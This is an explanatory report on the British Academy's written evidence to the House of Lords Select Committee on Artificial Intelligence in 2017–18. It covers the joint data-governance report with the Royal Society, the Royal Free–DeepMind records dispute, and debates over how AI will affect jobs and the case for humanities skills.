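# The British Academy's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2017–18)

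## The Lords inquiry and the Academy's submission

The British Academy is the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. In 2017 it sent written evidence (AIC0213) to an inquiry by the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI) of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. The committee published its findings on 16 April 2018 in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (the Lords report). The Academy's chief executive, Alun Evans, welcomed the report the same day and argued that technical work on AI should advance together with the "analytical and human-centred approach" of the humanities and social sciences (British Academy, 2018).

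### Select committees and written evidence

A select committee is a small group of members whom one House of Parliament appoints to investigate a subject and report back. It can gather evidence, question witnesses and make recommendations, but it cannot change the law or give orders to ministers. Its influence comes from publicity and from the convention that the government replies in writing, as the UK Government did here in *AI in the UK*. Some Lords committees are permanent, but the House set up the AI committee for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist once it had reported.

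Anyone may send written evidence to a House of Lords select committee. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) sets out the terms. A submission becomes the committee's property, and the committee decides whether to accept it as evidence. It normally puts accepted submissions on its website and deposits them in the Parliamentary Archives. Authors may then publish the text themselves if they say they wrote it for the committee.

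When the committee accepts written evidence, the document joins the public record of the inquiry, but members need not agree with it, quote it or act on it. Written evidence also goes without the questioning about weak points that witnesses face when they give oral evidence. A submission's influence therefore depends on how much use members make of it, and its presence in the archive does not show that it had any.

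### The inquiry of 2017–18

The House appointed the committee on 29 June 2017 and asked it to examine the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was a Liberal Democrat peer, a partner in the law firm DLA Piper and co-chair of Parliament's all-party group on AI. The committee's thirteen members also included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. Mateja Jamnik, a reader in AI at Cambridge, advised them on the technology. Before any academy urged it to consider historical work, the committee commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, to research the history of British government policy on AI, and it printed the result as an appendix.

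The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July 2017 with a deadline of 6 September, giving respondents seven weeks over the summer vacation. According to the Lords report, it received 223 pieces of written evidence. Between October and December it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, met researchers and start-ups in Cambridge, and learned from a data science firm how to program a neural network. When the House of Lords (2018) debated the report that November, Lord Clement-Jones recalled "an intensive nine-month period" and a high degree of unanimity.

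The call contained eleven questions in seven groups:

| Group | What the committee asked |
|---|---|
| The pace of technological change | 1. The current state of AI, the causes behind it, and its likely course over 5, 10 and 20 years<br>2. Whether AI deserves the current excitement |
| Impact on society | 3. How best to prepare the public, including for changes in jobs, education and skills<br>4. Who gains most and least from AI and data, and how to reduce the disparities |
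| Public perception | 5. Whether and how to improve public understanding of AI and engagement with it |
| Industry | 6. Which sectors stand to benefit and which do not<br>7. How to deal with the data monopolies of large corporations, and how to manage data for the public good |
| Ethics | 8. The ethical implications of AI, and how to resolve the harmful ones<br>9. When opaque, "black box" systems are acceptable and when they are not |
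| The role of the government | 10. What part the government should take, and whether and how to regulate AI |
| Learning from others | 11. Lessons from other countries and international organisations |

Only the first two questions, and to some extent the sixth, are mainly about the technology and its markets. The rest concern fairness, public understanding, law, ethics and the distribution of power. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and sociologists study these subjects, so most of the questions fell within the Academy's remit as a body for the humanities and social sciences.

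The format was less accommodating, because the committee wanted short responses with "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples. The first page of the call says that responses must not exceed six sides of A4, but the instructions at the back state this only as a strong preference and ask for a one-page summary with anything longer. Under either rule, respondents had room for a few proposals but little room to argue for them at length.

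### What the committee meant by AI

The call for evidence asked respondents to explain how they had defined artificial intelligence, and the committee received dozens of different definitions. It concluded that no widely accepted definition exists, adding in a footnote that this is perhaps unsurprising because there is no agreed definition of natural intelligence either. As a working definition, it used the government's wording from the Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017, which covers technologies that can do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as seeing, recognising speech and translating between languages. The committee added that present-day systems can usually learn or adapt. The white paper appeared more than two months after the deadline for evidence, so respondents who met that deadline did not have the definition the committee later used.

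The distinction between narrow and general AI was more important for the inquiry. A narrow system performs specific tasks, perhaps better than any person, and can do little else. Artificial general intelligence would match the whole range of human intellectual abilities and might exceed them. The Lords report deals with narrow systems unless it states otherwise. The committee saw "little to no progress" on general AI, citing written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford. Its members had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

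Most of the narrow systems under discussion used machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, the variety behind much of the excitement, passes data through many layers of simple connected units and adjusts the connections to make the outputs more accurate. The committee deliberately kept the broader term "AI" because the public knew it better and the field had changed direction before. In the 1980s, the commercial successes were "expert systems", which applied hand-written rules and could barely learn.

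The committee's focus on systems that learn from data suited the Academy, which had just spent months working on the rules for collecting and sharing data. Whoever sets those rules also shapes what such systems can do and to whom. A committee more worried about general AI would have wanted more evidence on how to control machines that outperform people, and less on data governance.

The committee's account of AI is now out of date. As of late 2026, general-purpose models write software, carry out long tasks as agents and prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. In the House of Lords debate *AI Systems* (2026), held that January, a minister told peers that some experts believed general AI could arrive by 2030.

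### The British Academy

The Academy was founded in 1902 and received its royal charter that year. It has more than 1,000 fellows. *British Academy*, a profile on the website of Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, describes it as a fellowship of scholars elected by their peers, a funder of research, and a "voice" that offers independent advice and contributes evidence to policy. The profile also lists championing the "role and value" of the humanities and social sciences as part of the Academy's mission.

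Most of the Academy's money comes from the state. According to Wikipedia's *British Academy*, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy provided £49.3 million of its £51.7 million of charitable income in 2022, or about 95 per cent. That was after the inquiry, but the article describes annual government grants as the Academy's main source of funds in general. In its response to a consultation on copyright and AI, the British Academy (2025) named the government and various charities as its funders, and said its purpose was to promote SHAPE, its later name for its subjects (social sciences, humanities and the arts for people and the economy). The business department also helped write the government's reply to the Lords report. The Academy is self-governing, and there is no sign that ministers influenced its evidence. Still, an organisation that relies on government funding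 has a standing reason to show government that its subjects are useful.

The Academy had expertise to offer on AI and data. It was running a project with the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, on data governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that decide how people may collect, share and use data. In January 2017 the project's co-chairs, the legal scholar Genevra Richardson and the plant biologist Ottoline Leyser, commented on the government's plans for robotics and AI. They welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation (British Academy, 2017). The project's report, *Data management and use*, called the "joint report" below, followed in June. Richardson (2017) introduced it in a short article, also titled *Data management and use*, on 28 June, the day before the House of Lords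 appointed its committee. She wrote that new uses of data could contribute greatly to human flourishing but also created dilemmas about how to balance risks and benefits. Academics, industry leaders, civil society groups and data specialists had taken part in the project. The Lords committee included the joint report in its short survey of recent work on AI.

During the same months, the Academy was campaigning for its subjects. Bournemouth University's *British Academy flagship skills project* (2017), a notice from February, describes a call for evidence on the skills that students of the arts, humanities and social sciences acquire and what these contribute to society and the economy. The Academy hoped to start a national debate. In April it responded to the government's plans for an industrial strategy. According to the British Academy's *Responses to consultations*, it encouraged ministers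 to consider the skills that "our disciplines" bring to the labour market, as well as the benefits of science and engineering.

An interest of this kind affects how much credit the Academy's different claims deserve, though it does not make them wrong. The Academy was hardly alone in having one. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS response to House of Lords AI committee inquiry September 2017* (2017) opens with a list of the society's goals, among them "strengthening the discipline of statistics". The Academy's proposals for governing data drew on work that it had done with scientists and that many outsiders had helped to shape. But when it told Parliament that an economy with more AI would need more humanities graduates, it was recommending its own field, and a reader should want evidence from elsewhere before accepting the point.

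### The submission as a document

The committee's list of witnesses confirms that the Academy submitted one piece of written evidence and gave no oral evidence. A search for the submission, AIC0213, found no copy, and the Academy's own chronological list of consultation responses has no entry between 3 July and 6 November 2017. The Academy's arguments therefore have to come from other documents, chiefly the joint report of June 2017 and Evans's statement of April 2018.

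*Written evidence (AIC0208)* (Koene, 2017) and the Royal Statistical Society's evidence (AIC0218) are numbered close to the Academy's submission, and both date from September 2017. The first is dated 10 September, four days after the deadline. If the committee numbered submissions roughly in order of arrival, the Academy's also arrived in September, perhaps slightly late.

The two neighbouring submissions also show that respondents had considerable freedom over format. Ansgar Koene, a researcher on algorithmic bias at the University of Nottingham, worked through the committee's questions in order, in 31 numbered paragraphs, and wrote "No comment" under the one on data monopolies. The statisticians began with an account of their society and a summary. Respondents did not have to answer every question, so the call for evidence does not show which ones the Academy answered. The most likely are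 question 3 (jobs and skills), question 7 (managing data for the public good), question 8 (ethics) and question 10 (the role of government), because the Academy's publications of the period bear most directly on them.

The Academy gave only written evidence, but this is not very significant, since the other three national academies (the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences) did the same. Koene, who had offered to appear, is not among the oral witnesses either. The committee did question people from the Academy's disciplines: the historian David Edgerton, the lawyers Karen Yeung and Chris Reed, and Mercedes Bunz, who works on communications and media. But the Academy as an institution missed the chance to defend its proposals under questioning.

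Evans's statement is the best outline of the Academy's case at the end of the inquiry. Evans welcomed the committee's ethical principles and linked them to the idea that technology should serve "human flourishing and the common good". On jobs, Evans called the future of work uncertain and wanted flexible, creative workers, qualities that Evans credited to degrees in the humanities and social sciences. Evans also announced a further project with the Royal Society on the effects of AI on work, with findings due that summer.

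Evans cited the joint report for the argument about human flourishing and did not mention AIC0213. This makes the joint report a natural but imperfect substitute for the missing text on questions of ethics and data. Two academies wrote it, it covers the governance of data rather than AI as such, and they finished it before the Lords inquiry began.

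## Human flourishing and the oversight of data

The joint report's argument on ethics and data comes down to three premises:

1. New uses of data create choices that existing rules do not settle.
2. These choices set real interests against each other.
3. The public will lose trust in the whole system unless somebody deals with the choices promptly and in plain view.

The Academy and the Royal Society (the Academies) concluded that those who govern data should make choices openly and by a stated principle, and that a new "stewardship body" should oversee the whole system. In their summary of the Academies' report, Leyser and Richardson described these as choices about who gains most from capturing and analysing data and who bears the most risk.

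### Where existing rules run out

Britain already had data protection law in 2017, and a regulator to enforce it, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Richardson complained that governance had developed piecemeal and neglected data that organisations link across sectors.

The Academies traced the problem to a change in how organisations handle data. Traditionally, an organisation collected data for a purpose, processed them and applied the result, so a person could give meaningful consent at the start. The Royal Society's *Data governance*, a workshop report from November 2020, restates the Academies' view that this sequence has become a network. Collection and use are now hard to separate, harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive facts, and the record of where data came from is often lost when companies trade them. These changes strain the concepts of privacy, ownership and consent.

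Smart electricity meters are a good example. Michael Veale, then a doctoral researcher at University College London, covered them in *Data management and use: case studies of technologies and governance*, which he wrote for the Academies' working group. A smart meter measures and transmits a household's consumption in real time. Researchers have used these readings to work out which appliances people use and when, and even which television channel or website they are viewing. Customers who agree to a smart meter because they want accurate bills have not obviously agreed to any of this.

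The Academies held a seminar on priorities for data governance on 16 October 2017, while the Lords committee was hearing witnesses. Participants pointed out that data protection rules do not apply to anonymised data. They also worried about companies that promise not to share a customer's data but infer the customer's preferences and sell those instead. The second example is less clearly a gap in the law, since inferences about an identifiable person are arguably personal data too. The seminar note carries a disclaimer that it represents neither the Academies' views nor those of individual participants, but it is still useful evidence of what people who worked with data thought the law had missed.

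### Interests in conflict

The joint report pairs goals that can pull against each other. The Royal Society's later summary reduces them to three pairs:

- using data to improve services, without limiting the information or choices available to people;
- promoting benefits fairly across society, while keeping the risks to individuals, communities and organisations acceptable;
- promoting innovation, while addressing society's needs and reflecting the public interest.

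These are so general that almost everyone would endorse both halves of each pair. The conflict is easier to see in Veale's study of smart meters. The UK gave consumers rights over how detailed their readings would be. But European cost-benefit analyses found the meters were broadly worth their cost only if energy companies made most of the possible operational savings, which depend on detailed data. A household that limits its readings therefore protects its privacy but slightly weakens the economic case for the scheme. Veale thought the German system offered a way to address this, which suggests good design can ease some of these conflicts.

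Other writers doubt that the conflict is as deep as the Academies believed. *Data solidarity* accepts that individual rights sometimes clash with collective goods, but argues that in many situations the two are not opposed in principle. Inequity, for example, hurts society as a whole as well as the people it directly affects. Sociology Lens' *Against false dichotomies in the politics and ethics of big data* makes a similar point about care.data, a plan to pool family doctors' records in England, which the National Health Service (NHS) abandoned in 2016. It found that the many patients who opted out were expressing distrust of the institutions that would share the data and the benefits, rather than putting their privacy above medical research.

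If that is right, the second premise is too strong, because some apparent conflicts between privacy and the public good are disputes about who is in charge. But this helps the Academies' conclusion, because changing how an institution makes decisions may win over patients who object to its process, though not those who simply value privacy more than research.

### Human flourishing and the four principles

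The Academies' overarching principle is that data governance systems should promote human flourishing. They described flourishing as multi-dimensional, dynamic and dependent on context. It includes wellbeing and the need of individuals and communities to prosper. The Academies wanted people who disagree about a use of data to remember that "society does not serve data" and that data should serve human communities. The Royal Society's *Flourishing in data enabled society* (2019), written with other European academies, shortens this to "data serving humanity".

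Four further principles complement it:

- **Protect individual and collective rights and interests.** Protection should cover tangible harms, such as discriminatory treatment, and intangible ones, such as exclusion from opportunities. It should extend to collective goods such as the environment as well as to individual goods such as health.
- **Make trade-offs transparently, accountably and inclusively.** Decisions should involve many stakeholders, including people whose expertise is not of the traditional kind. Transparency is not enough without accountability.
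- **Enhance existing democratic governance.** Data use should support democratic processes and be subject to democratic oversight, and regulators should have the powers and resources to achieve their aims.
- **Seek out good practice, and learn from success and failure.**

Of the four principles, only the one about rights and interests concerns what a decision should protect, while the others are mainly about how to make decisions and improve on them. The Academies did not rank the four or explain what to do when an open and democratic process produces a decision that harms a minority's interests.

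### A body to watch the whole system

The Academies also listed the functions that any system of data governance has to perform, in an "ABC":

| Function | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Anticipate, monitor and evaluate | Considering alternative futures, managing risks, keeping pace with change and reflecting on performance |
| Build practices and set standards | Improving well-founded practices and spreading them quickly across sectors |
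| Clarify, enforce and remedy | Arranging for evidence, debate and decisions, and for incentives, permissions, penalties and remedies for harm |

Many organisations already do parts of this work, including the ICO, the UK Statistics Authority, research funders, universities, the courts and professional societies. The Academies worried that nobody checked whether these efforts together covered everything needed. They therefore wanted a stewardship body to look for gaps and press others to fill them.

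The joint report lists six qualities that the body should have. It should be independent of industry, civil society, academia and government; deeply connected to diverse communities; expert across disciplines; tightly coupled to decision-making; durable and visible; and national in focus but globally relevant. Independence and closeness to decisions are hard to combine, because a body that helps to shape ministers' agendas may start to share their outlook. The report acknowledges that one group could capture the body and suggests openness as the likely safeguard.

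The seminar papers show that much was still undecided. Michelle Brook and Anthony Zacharzewski of the Democratic Society, which works on public participation, wanted the stewardship body to take every significant decision in the open and to hear from citizens directly. They thought a few lay members would be a poor substitute, since lay members may become expert enough to adopt one side's arguments. Simon Burall of Involve, another participation charity, thought that organisations that hold data should engage the public themselves rather than leave this to a central body. Under his plan, the stewardship body would combine public views from different sectors and press organisations to respond.

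The proposed body for overseeing data could have taken several legal forms. Participants in the seminar admired the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which had guided a divisive debate and allowed progress on in vitro fertilisation. The Nuffield Foundation was planning a convention on data ethics, independent of government, that might use the Nuffield Council on Bioethics as a model. In 2018, when the government consulted on its planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the British Academy and Royal Society supported a body with a statutory basis but no regulatory powers. They feared that a regulatory role would discourage others from engaging with it. If experience showed that regulators ignored the body, Parliament could oblige them to consult it and take account of its recommendations.

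The fertility authority is an awkward precedent for this choice. It licenses clinics and embryo research and can refuse or withdraw a licence, a power the Academies did not want the new body to have. That power may be a large part of why the authority is known for steering debate.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

A dispute over hospital records shows how the principles could be used. In July 2015, clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, approached DeepMind, a Google-owned company with no experience of providing healthcare. They wanted an app that would alert staff to acute kidney injury. To build and test it, the trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients without asking for their consent. The trust justified this by saying DeepMind had a direct care relationship with every patient, as a doctor or nurse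 would.

The public learned the scale of the arrangement from a leaked document. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence supported the use of health data, but argued in *Google's NHS deal does not bode well for the future of data-sharing* (2016) that people should be able to scrutinise how organisations exchange data about them. In July 2017, days after the joint report came out, the ICO ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law.

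Human flourishing does not settle the case, because people flourish both when kidney injury is treated earlier and when they can confide in a doctor without wondering who else will read the notes. The principle about rights and interests helps a little more. Many of the 1.6 million patients would never need the app, so they bore a risk to their privacy with little prospect of benefit. The trust could reply that kidney injury can strike almost any patient, and that staff need previous test results to recognise it. The choice between these positions depends on how many records the app needed, which is a question for clinicians and engineers.

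The trust clearly did badly on the principle about trade-offs, because patients had no part in the decision and learned its extent only through a leak. It also did badly on learning from failure, since the care.data scheme had already run into trouble over patients' privacy. Lawrence cited that scheme as an example of how organisations can misjudge the balance.

So the way the trust made the deal violates the principles, but they don't establish whether the deal itself would have been acceptable if made openly. They also provide no way to decide what the NHS should receive in return for valuable data, or how much market power one company should gain from them. Winter and Davidson (2019), in *Big data governance of personal health information and challenges to contextual integrity*, studied the same partnership using a more specific idea, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity.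 On this view, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people disclosed it. Patients expect a consultant to see their blood tests, but few would expect an AI company to receive their whole record. This test is more definite than flourishing, but it tends to favour existing expectations and may count against new uses that patients would come to welcome.

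The case is also a problem for the first premise. The ICO decided it under a law in force since 2000, so existing rules did settle the main legal question, but about a year after the leak and nearly two years after the clinicians approached DeepMind. Here the system lacked early warning, which is more a gap in the "anticipate" function than a missing rule.

### Is flourishing too vague?

People on both sides of a dispute can appeal to flourishing. Seminar participants used it to support measuring air quality in cities and finding rogue landlords, but they also said that security agencies collect data on suspects to "let society as a whole flourish". That may be true, but a principle that supports both air-quality monitoring and covert surveillance does little to distinguish acceptable uses of data from unacceptable ones. In the security discussion, necessity and proportionality limited what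 agencies could do, and participants described both as embedded in the agencies' decisions.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. A paper on the British Academy's website calls the "good digital society" ill-defined and contested, even though governments, companies and campaigners all invoke it. Stahl's book chapter on the ethics of AI also gives human flourishing a central place, then discusses the principle-based approach now common in the field. Flourishing is an old and respectable idea in moral philosophy, but philosophers have always disagreed about what it involves.

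The Academies' best defence is that they never offered flourishing as a formula. According to the Royal Society, the principles are a framework for "well-founded debate" about the tensions in data governance. On this reading, the parties have to argue about flourishing, so a company that wants hospital records must explain how the project would serve people and cannot simply point to the value of the data. That requirement is useful, but the outcome still depends mostly on the procedural principles. If the procedure is poor or a powerful party dominates it, an appeal to flourishing will not fix it.

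### Would the new body duplicate the regulator?

The Academies anticipated this objection. The British Academy's *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), the press release for the joint report, explained that the body would steward the work of the ICO and others rather than replace them. The Academies had also consulted the organisations most likely to feel threatened by the new body. The Royal Society's *Submissions to our Call for Evidence* lists the ICO and the National Data Guardian, who watches over the use of health data, among those who gave evidence to the project.

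Participants in the October seminar called the ICO a world-class regulator and noted that new European rules would soon strengthen it. But they also said that no organisation coordinated the various regulators, that the rules for non-personal data had gaps, and that no one was responsible for anticipating ethical problems across all sectors. The ICO assesses whether a use of personal data is lawful, but a lawful use can still be unfair or unwise.

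This is a good answer to the charge of duplication, but it means the stewardship body's success would depend on whether hospitals, companies and ministers chose to follow its advice. If the body had existed in 2015 and had heard about the Royal Free's plans, it could have advised the trust to consult its patients and published that advice, but it could not have stopped the transfer. The Academies accepted that the body might need to perform some functions itself if nobody else could, but in general they wanted it to recommend action to others.

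The field was also becoming crowded, and a new body meant to coordinate fragmented oversight could easily add to the fragmentation. By 2018 the British Academy and Royal Society were urging the government's new centre, the AI council, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a data ethics body in which both Academies were partners) to agree on complementary roles.

### Fear of data and shortage of data

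The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, disagreed with the Academies about priorities. It argued in its written evidence to the Lords inquiry that fears about AI were overstated and that the supply of data mattered more. If so, a government that concentrates on oversight is working on the smaller problem and may make the larger one worse. A hospital that delays a useful app for a year of consultation also harms the patients who would have benefited, even though nobody can identify them.

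Participants at a seminar held by the British Academy and Royal Society described access to data as the biggest problem for innovators and small companies. They discussed data trusts, which are frameworks for negotiating the terms of data sharing between organisations, and technologies that allow analysis without exposing sensitive information. In 2018 the two academies told the government that its list of topics for the new centre focused on problems and had too little about opportunities. They also acknowledged that ethics and innovation are sometimes in tension.

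The Academies differed from the think tank over what makes data available. They thought that people would keep providing data only if they trusted the system, and the care.data scheme supports this view. The NHS had the records and good uses for them, but abandoned the scheme because too many people distrusted its plans. Participants at the seminar also discussed research by the Wellcome Trust and Understanding Patient Data, which found that people tend to support the use of health data in research when they see a public benefit.

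The argument is less convincing for commercial services. Participants noted that people keep sharing data with companies they feel are abusing it, because the services are convenient. People who distrust an organisation withhold their data only where they can do so without losing much, as patients could with care.data. In health, good governance and a good supply of data probably go together. In consumer markets, a company can collect plenty of data even if its users don't trust it, so the case for oversight has to rest on fairness to users.

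By the 2020s the argument about data supply had extended to books, articles and images. The Academies had already listed ownership among the concepts under strain, and held a seminar on it with the trade association techUK in October 2018. At the 2020 workshop, the anthropologist Hannah Knox observed that people often link making something with owning it, and that ownership tends to become contentious when things change hands. Copyright has become contentious in this way because AI developers train their models on other people's work.

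The government consulted on copyright and AI in December 2024. The British Academy's *Response to the UK Government consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sent in March, opens by recognising that advanced computing is changing the environment in which scholars produce research. The scholars the Academy represents have interests on both sides, since they write books that developers want as training data, and some also need to run software over large collections of other people's texts.

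## Work, skills and the humanities and social sciences

In the British Academy statement of April 2018, Evans claimed that people need the humanities and social sciences to develop and govern AI well, and that an economy changed by AI will need the skills of graduates in these subjects. A person could accept one claim and reject the other. For example, a government might want a few good philosophers to advise it on AI but see no reason to want more philosophy graduates.

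### What the disciplines contribute

Evans said only that technical work "should go hand in hand" with these subjects, not that AI is impossible without them. This weaker wording is sensible, because engineers and mathematicians have built very capable systems with little help from historians or lawyers. Other disciplines are more clearly needed once an organisation uses a system to make decisions about people.

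The geographer Alan Wilson, a fellow of both Academies, had recently stepped down as head of the Alan Turing Institute. In *The challenges of AI and the future of work*, Wilson (2018) gave the examples of a machine that makes medical diagnoses and one that sets insurance premiums. He asked whether such decisions are fair and unbiased, and whether they are transparent enough for anyone to defend.

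The insurance example shows how philosophy can help. An insurer can check a model's predictions against customers' later claims, but an accurate model may still be unfair. One view of fairness is that people who pose the same risk should pay the same premium. Another is that nobody should pay more because of something they could not help, such as an inherited disease. An engineer can program either rule but has no technical reason to prefer one.

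The diagnosis example raises legal questions. If a system misses a tumour, the patient needs to know whether the hospital, the doctor or the manufacturer is liable. The court may also need to know how the system reached its answer, so decisions about liability affect what engineers have to build.

Economists study who gains and who loses, which an average rise in productivity does not show. Historians can show what happened with earlier technologies. Richardson (2018), in *Gauging the impact of artificial intelligence on work*, cited the economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider on the people technological change harms before its benefits arrive.

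Edgerton reminded the Select Committee that in 1963 Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, thought computers already had powers of memory and judgment far beyond any human's, and expected the white-collar professions to suffer particularly badly. That forecast was at least half a century early, which is a much better reason to distrust confident dates than to think the professions are safe now.

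### Support from outside the Academy

Some technologists, who have no duty to promote the Academy's subjects, agree with the first claim. When the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited Cambridge, Microsoft Research told members that a central problem with computer science education was that computer scientists did all or most of the teaching. The committee thought that experts from different disciplines would have to work closely together to assess AI's effects on work, politics and health care.

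More recent support comes from the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the transcript of a hearing that April. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who co-wrote a review of AI policy for Theresa May's government, told MPs that AI has a "sociotechnical aspect" because it involves people using the technology. Neil Lawrence, the critic of the Royal Free's deal with DeepMind, cited the Horizon scandal as an example of what can happen when an organisation imposes a technology on people without involving them. In that scandal, the Post Office prosecuted branch managers, relying on faulty accounting software.

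Lawrence's alternative was a project in South Cambridgeshire, where council planning officers and two universities are building AI tools for the officers' work, at a cost of about £20,000. This supports only part of the Academy's claim, because Lawrence wanted the people who do the job to help design the tools, and a council could do this without consulting social scientists. Social scientists are good at finding out what users need and how institutions fail, but others can do this too.

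All of this evidence is the opinion of experienced people, none of whom compared AI projects that included scholars from the humanities and social sciences with projects that did not. Their testimony makes it plausible that technical teams working alone miss important things, but it does not show how much these scholars would catch or whether anyone would listen to them.

### The 2025 panel

The Academy returned to its first claim on 11 February 2025 with a panel on the role of its disciplines in "aligning AI with the public interest". The panel was part of the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. In technical research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The Academy was asking the prior question of what goals would serve the public. This would give its subjects a stronger role than Evans had described,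 because they would help decide what AI is for.

The social psychologist Sonia Livingstone chaired the panel. Two of the four speakers, Sarah Gold of Projects by IF and John Taylor of action.ai, ran companies, so the British Academy did not invite only academics. But the Academy said the panel would consider the "unique value" of SHAPE disciplines, and in doing so assumed much of what a sceptic would want it to prove.

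The other two speakers were Kate Miltner, who lectures on data, AI and society at Sheffield, and Shalom Lappin, a fellow of the Academy and a professor of natural language processing. Natural language processing is the study of how computers handle human language, and it produced the methods behind today's chatbots. The Academy therefore has some technical expertise of its own, and its subjects overlap with AI research more than "hand in hand" suggests.

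### What graduates can do

The second claim is that AI will increase demand for flexible and creative workers, and that degrees in the humanities and social sciences produce such workers. Evans treated the second part as something "we know".

The Academy's 2017 skills project was meant to provide evidence for it. As Bournemouth University reported, the Academy also asked what skills employers want and what skills will be needed in future. It invited universities, learned societies, careers services, students, employers and policymakers to reply in no more than 3,000 words, with concrete examples where possible.

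This is a reasonable way to describe what graduates can do, but a poor way to find out whether their degrees gave them those skills. Flexible and creative teenagers may be more likely to choose these subjects, and the people most likely to reply were those who already valued the subjects. To support Evans's claim, researchers would need to compare how well similar students who took different degrees adapted when their jobs changed.

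The British Academy promoted quantitative skills alongside the humanities and social sciences. In October 2016 it argued that everybody should study quantitative skills until the age of 18. In January 2017 it called for the national expansion of Q-Step, a programme that teaches quantitative methods to social science students. This work suggests that the Academy was interested in more than recruiting students to the humanities.

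### The 2018 review of AI and work

*The impact of artificial intelligence on work* (Crafts, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2018) provided evidence on the first step in September 2018, five months after Evans's statement. The 42-page report reviewed the research for the two Academies. According to the British Academy's *The future of work is in our hands* (2018), the consultancy Frontier Economics collected more than 160 English-language documents published since 2000, including journal articles and reports by governments, think tanks and other consultancies. The Academies added what they learned at two seminars with researchers and AI practitioners.

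The Academies saw a consensus emerging that 10 to 30 per cent of UK jobs are automatable. About 32 million people were in work in Britain at the time, so this meant roughly three million to almost ten million jobs. The Academies admitted that researchers had made little progress in narrowing the range. Frontier Economics explained in *AI and work* that the overall effect on employment over the next decade or so would depend on the balance between immediate job losses and effects that increase employment. Richardson thought the evidence made both the "end of work" and a future in which employment hardly changes unlikely.

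### Why the estimates differ

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found estimates that between 10 and 50 per cent of jobs in developed economies were at risk from automation, and traced the history of the methods behind them. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed which occupations were most susceptible to current or near-future technology, and concluded that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk. Jeremy Bowles applied the same method to the European Union and got 54 per cent.

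In 2016 economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) looked at the tasks within each job instead. A bookkeeper, for example, might spend most of the week entering figures and the rest dealing with clients. A study of whole occupations may count that job as lost, while a study of tasks may find that software can take over the data entry but the firm still needs a person for the clients. The economists concluded that most jobs included tasks that machines could not yet do.

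John Hawksworth and Richard Berriman used the task-based method in a 2017 report for the accountancy firm PwC. They estimated that up to 30 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation by the 2030s, including 56 per cent of jobs in transport and storage. But they expected economic growth to create enough new jobs to keep total employment about the same.

Both methods also measure what technology could do, but employers may not use it if a machine costs more than a worker or customers prefer a person. The Academies similarly said that political, economic and cultural factors, as well as technology, shape work. The legal scholar Richard Susskind objected more fundamentally that organisations often redesign jobs around a new technology instead of automating the old tasks one by one. He told the Lords committee that many predictions of job losses were "entirely unreliable".

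These criticisms weaken the consensus that the Academies reported. Bowles borrowed a method from Frey and Osborne, and PwC borrowed one from the OECD, so the estimates are not independent. If studies share a mistaken assumption, they can agree and still be wrong. The range of 10 to 30 per cent is better read as a summary of what researchers thought in 2018 than as a measurement with known error.

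Studies of past automation don't rely on predictions about future machines, but their findings also differ. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots had clearly reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. David Autor concluded that automation had often complemented human labour and raised earnings. Both could be right, since a technology can reduce jobs and wages in some areas while the wider economy gains.

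### Who bears the cost

Richardson wrote that new technologies raise productivity, employment and wealth in the long run but badly hurt some people in the meantime, and that lower-paid and lower-qualified workers tend to be affected most. The Academies feared that AI would widen inequality, at least in the short term. They wanted ministers to improve digital skills, help displaced workers retrain, deal with insecure incomes and biased algorithms at work, and spread the benefits of AI across communities.

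This finding is hard to reconcile with Evans's claim about graduates. If the least qualified workers face the greatest losses, the most urgent task is to help people who may never go to university, such as redundant lorry drivers, and a larger supply of humanities graduates does little for them. Wilson instead expected AI to "hollow out" jobs in the middle, leaving demand for highly skilled workers and for services that machines cannot provide. Some predictions put the losses as high as half of all employment, well above the range in the review that Wilson had helped to write.

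The Academies' recommendation on education also differed from Evans's. They wanted pupils over 16 to study a broader mixture of sciences, mathematics, arts and humanities. Three of the review's four authors were fellows of the Royal Society, so this was not only a case of humanities scholars promoting their own subjects. The reasoning is also sound, because if nobody can predict which skills employers will want, it is risky for a teenager to drop most subjects at 16, as pupils in England usually do. But it supports breadth rather than the humanities in particular, since a student who goes on to study only history has specialised as much as one who studies only engineering.

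Witnesses with no stake in the Academy's subjects gave the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence similar advice. Andrew Orlowski, a technology journalist, complained that a London primary school taught algorithms every week but history only once or twice a term. The think tank Future Advocacy wanted schools to encourage creativity, adaptability, caring and interpersonal skills alongside coding. The PHG Foundation, which works on health policy, thought AI would struggle to displace creativity, social interaction, manual dexterity and intelligence. The committee also expected the skills taught in arts and humanities subjects to become more important.

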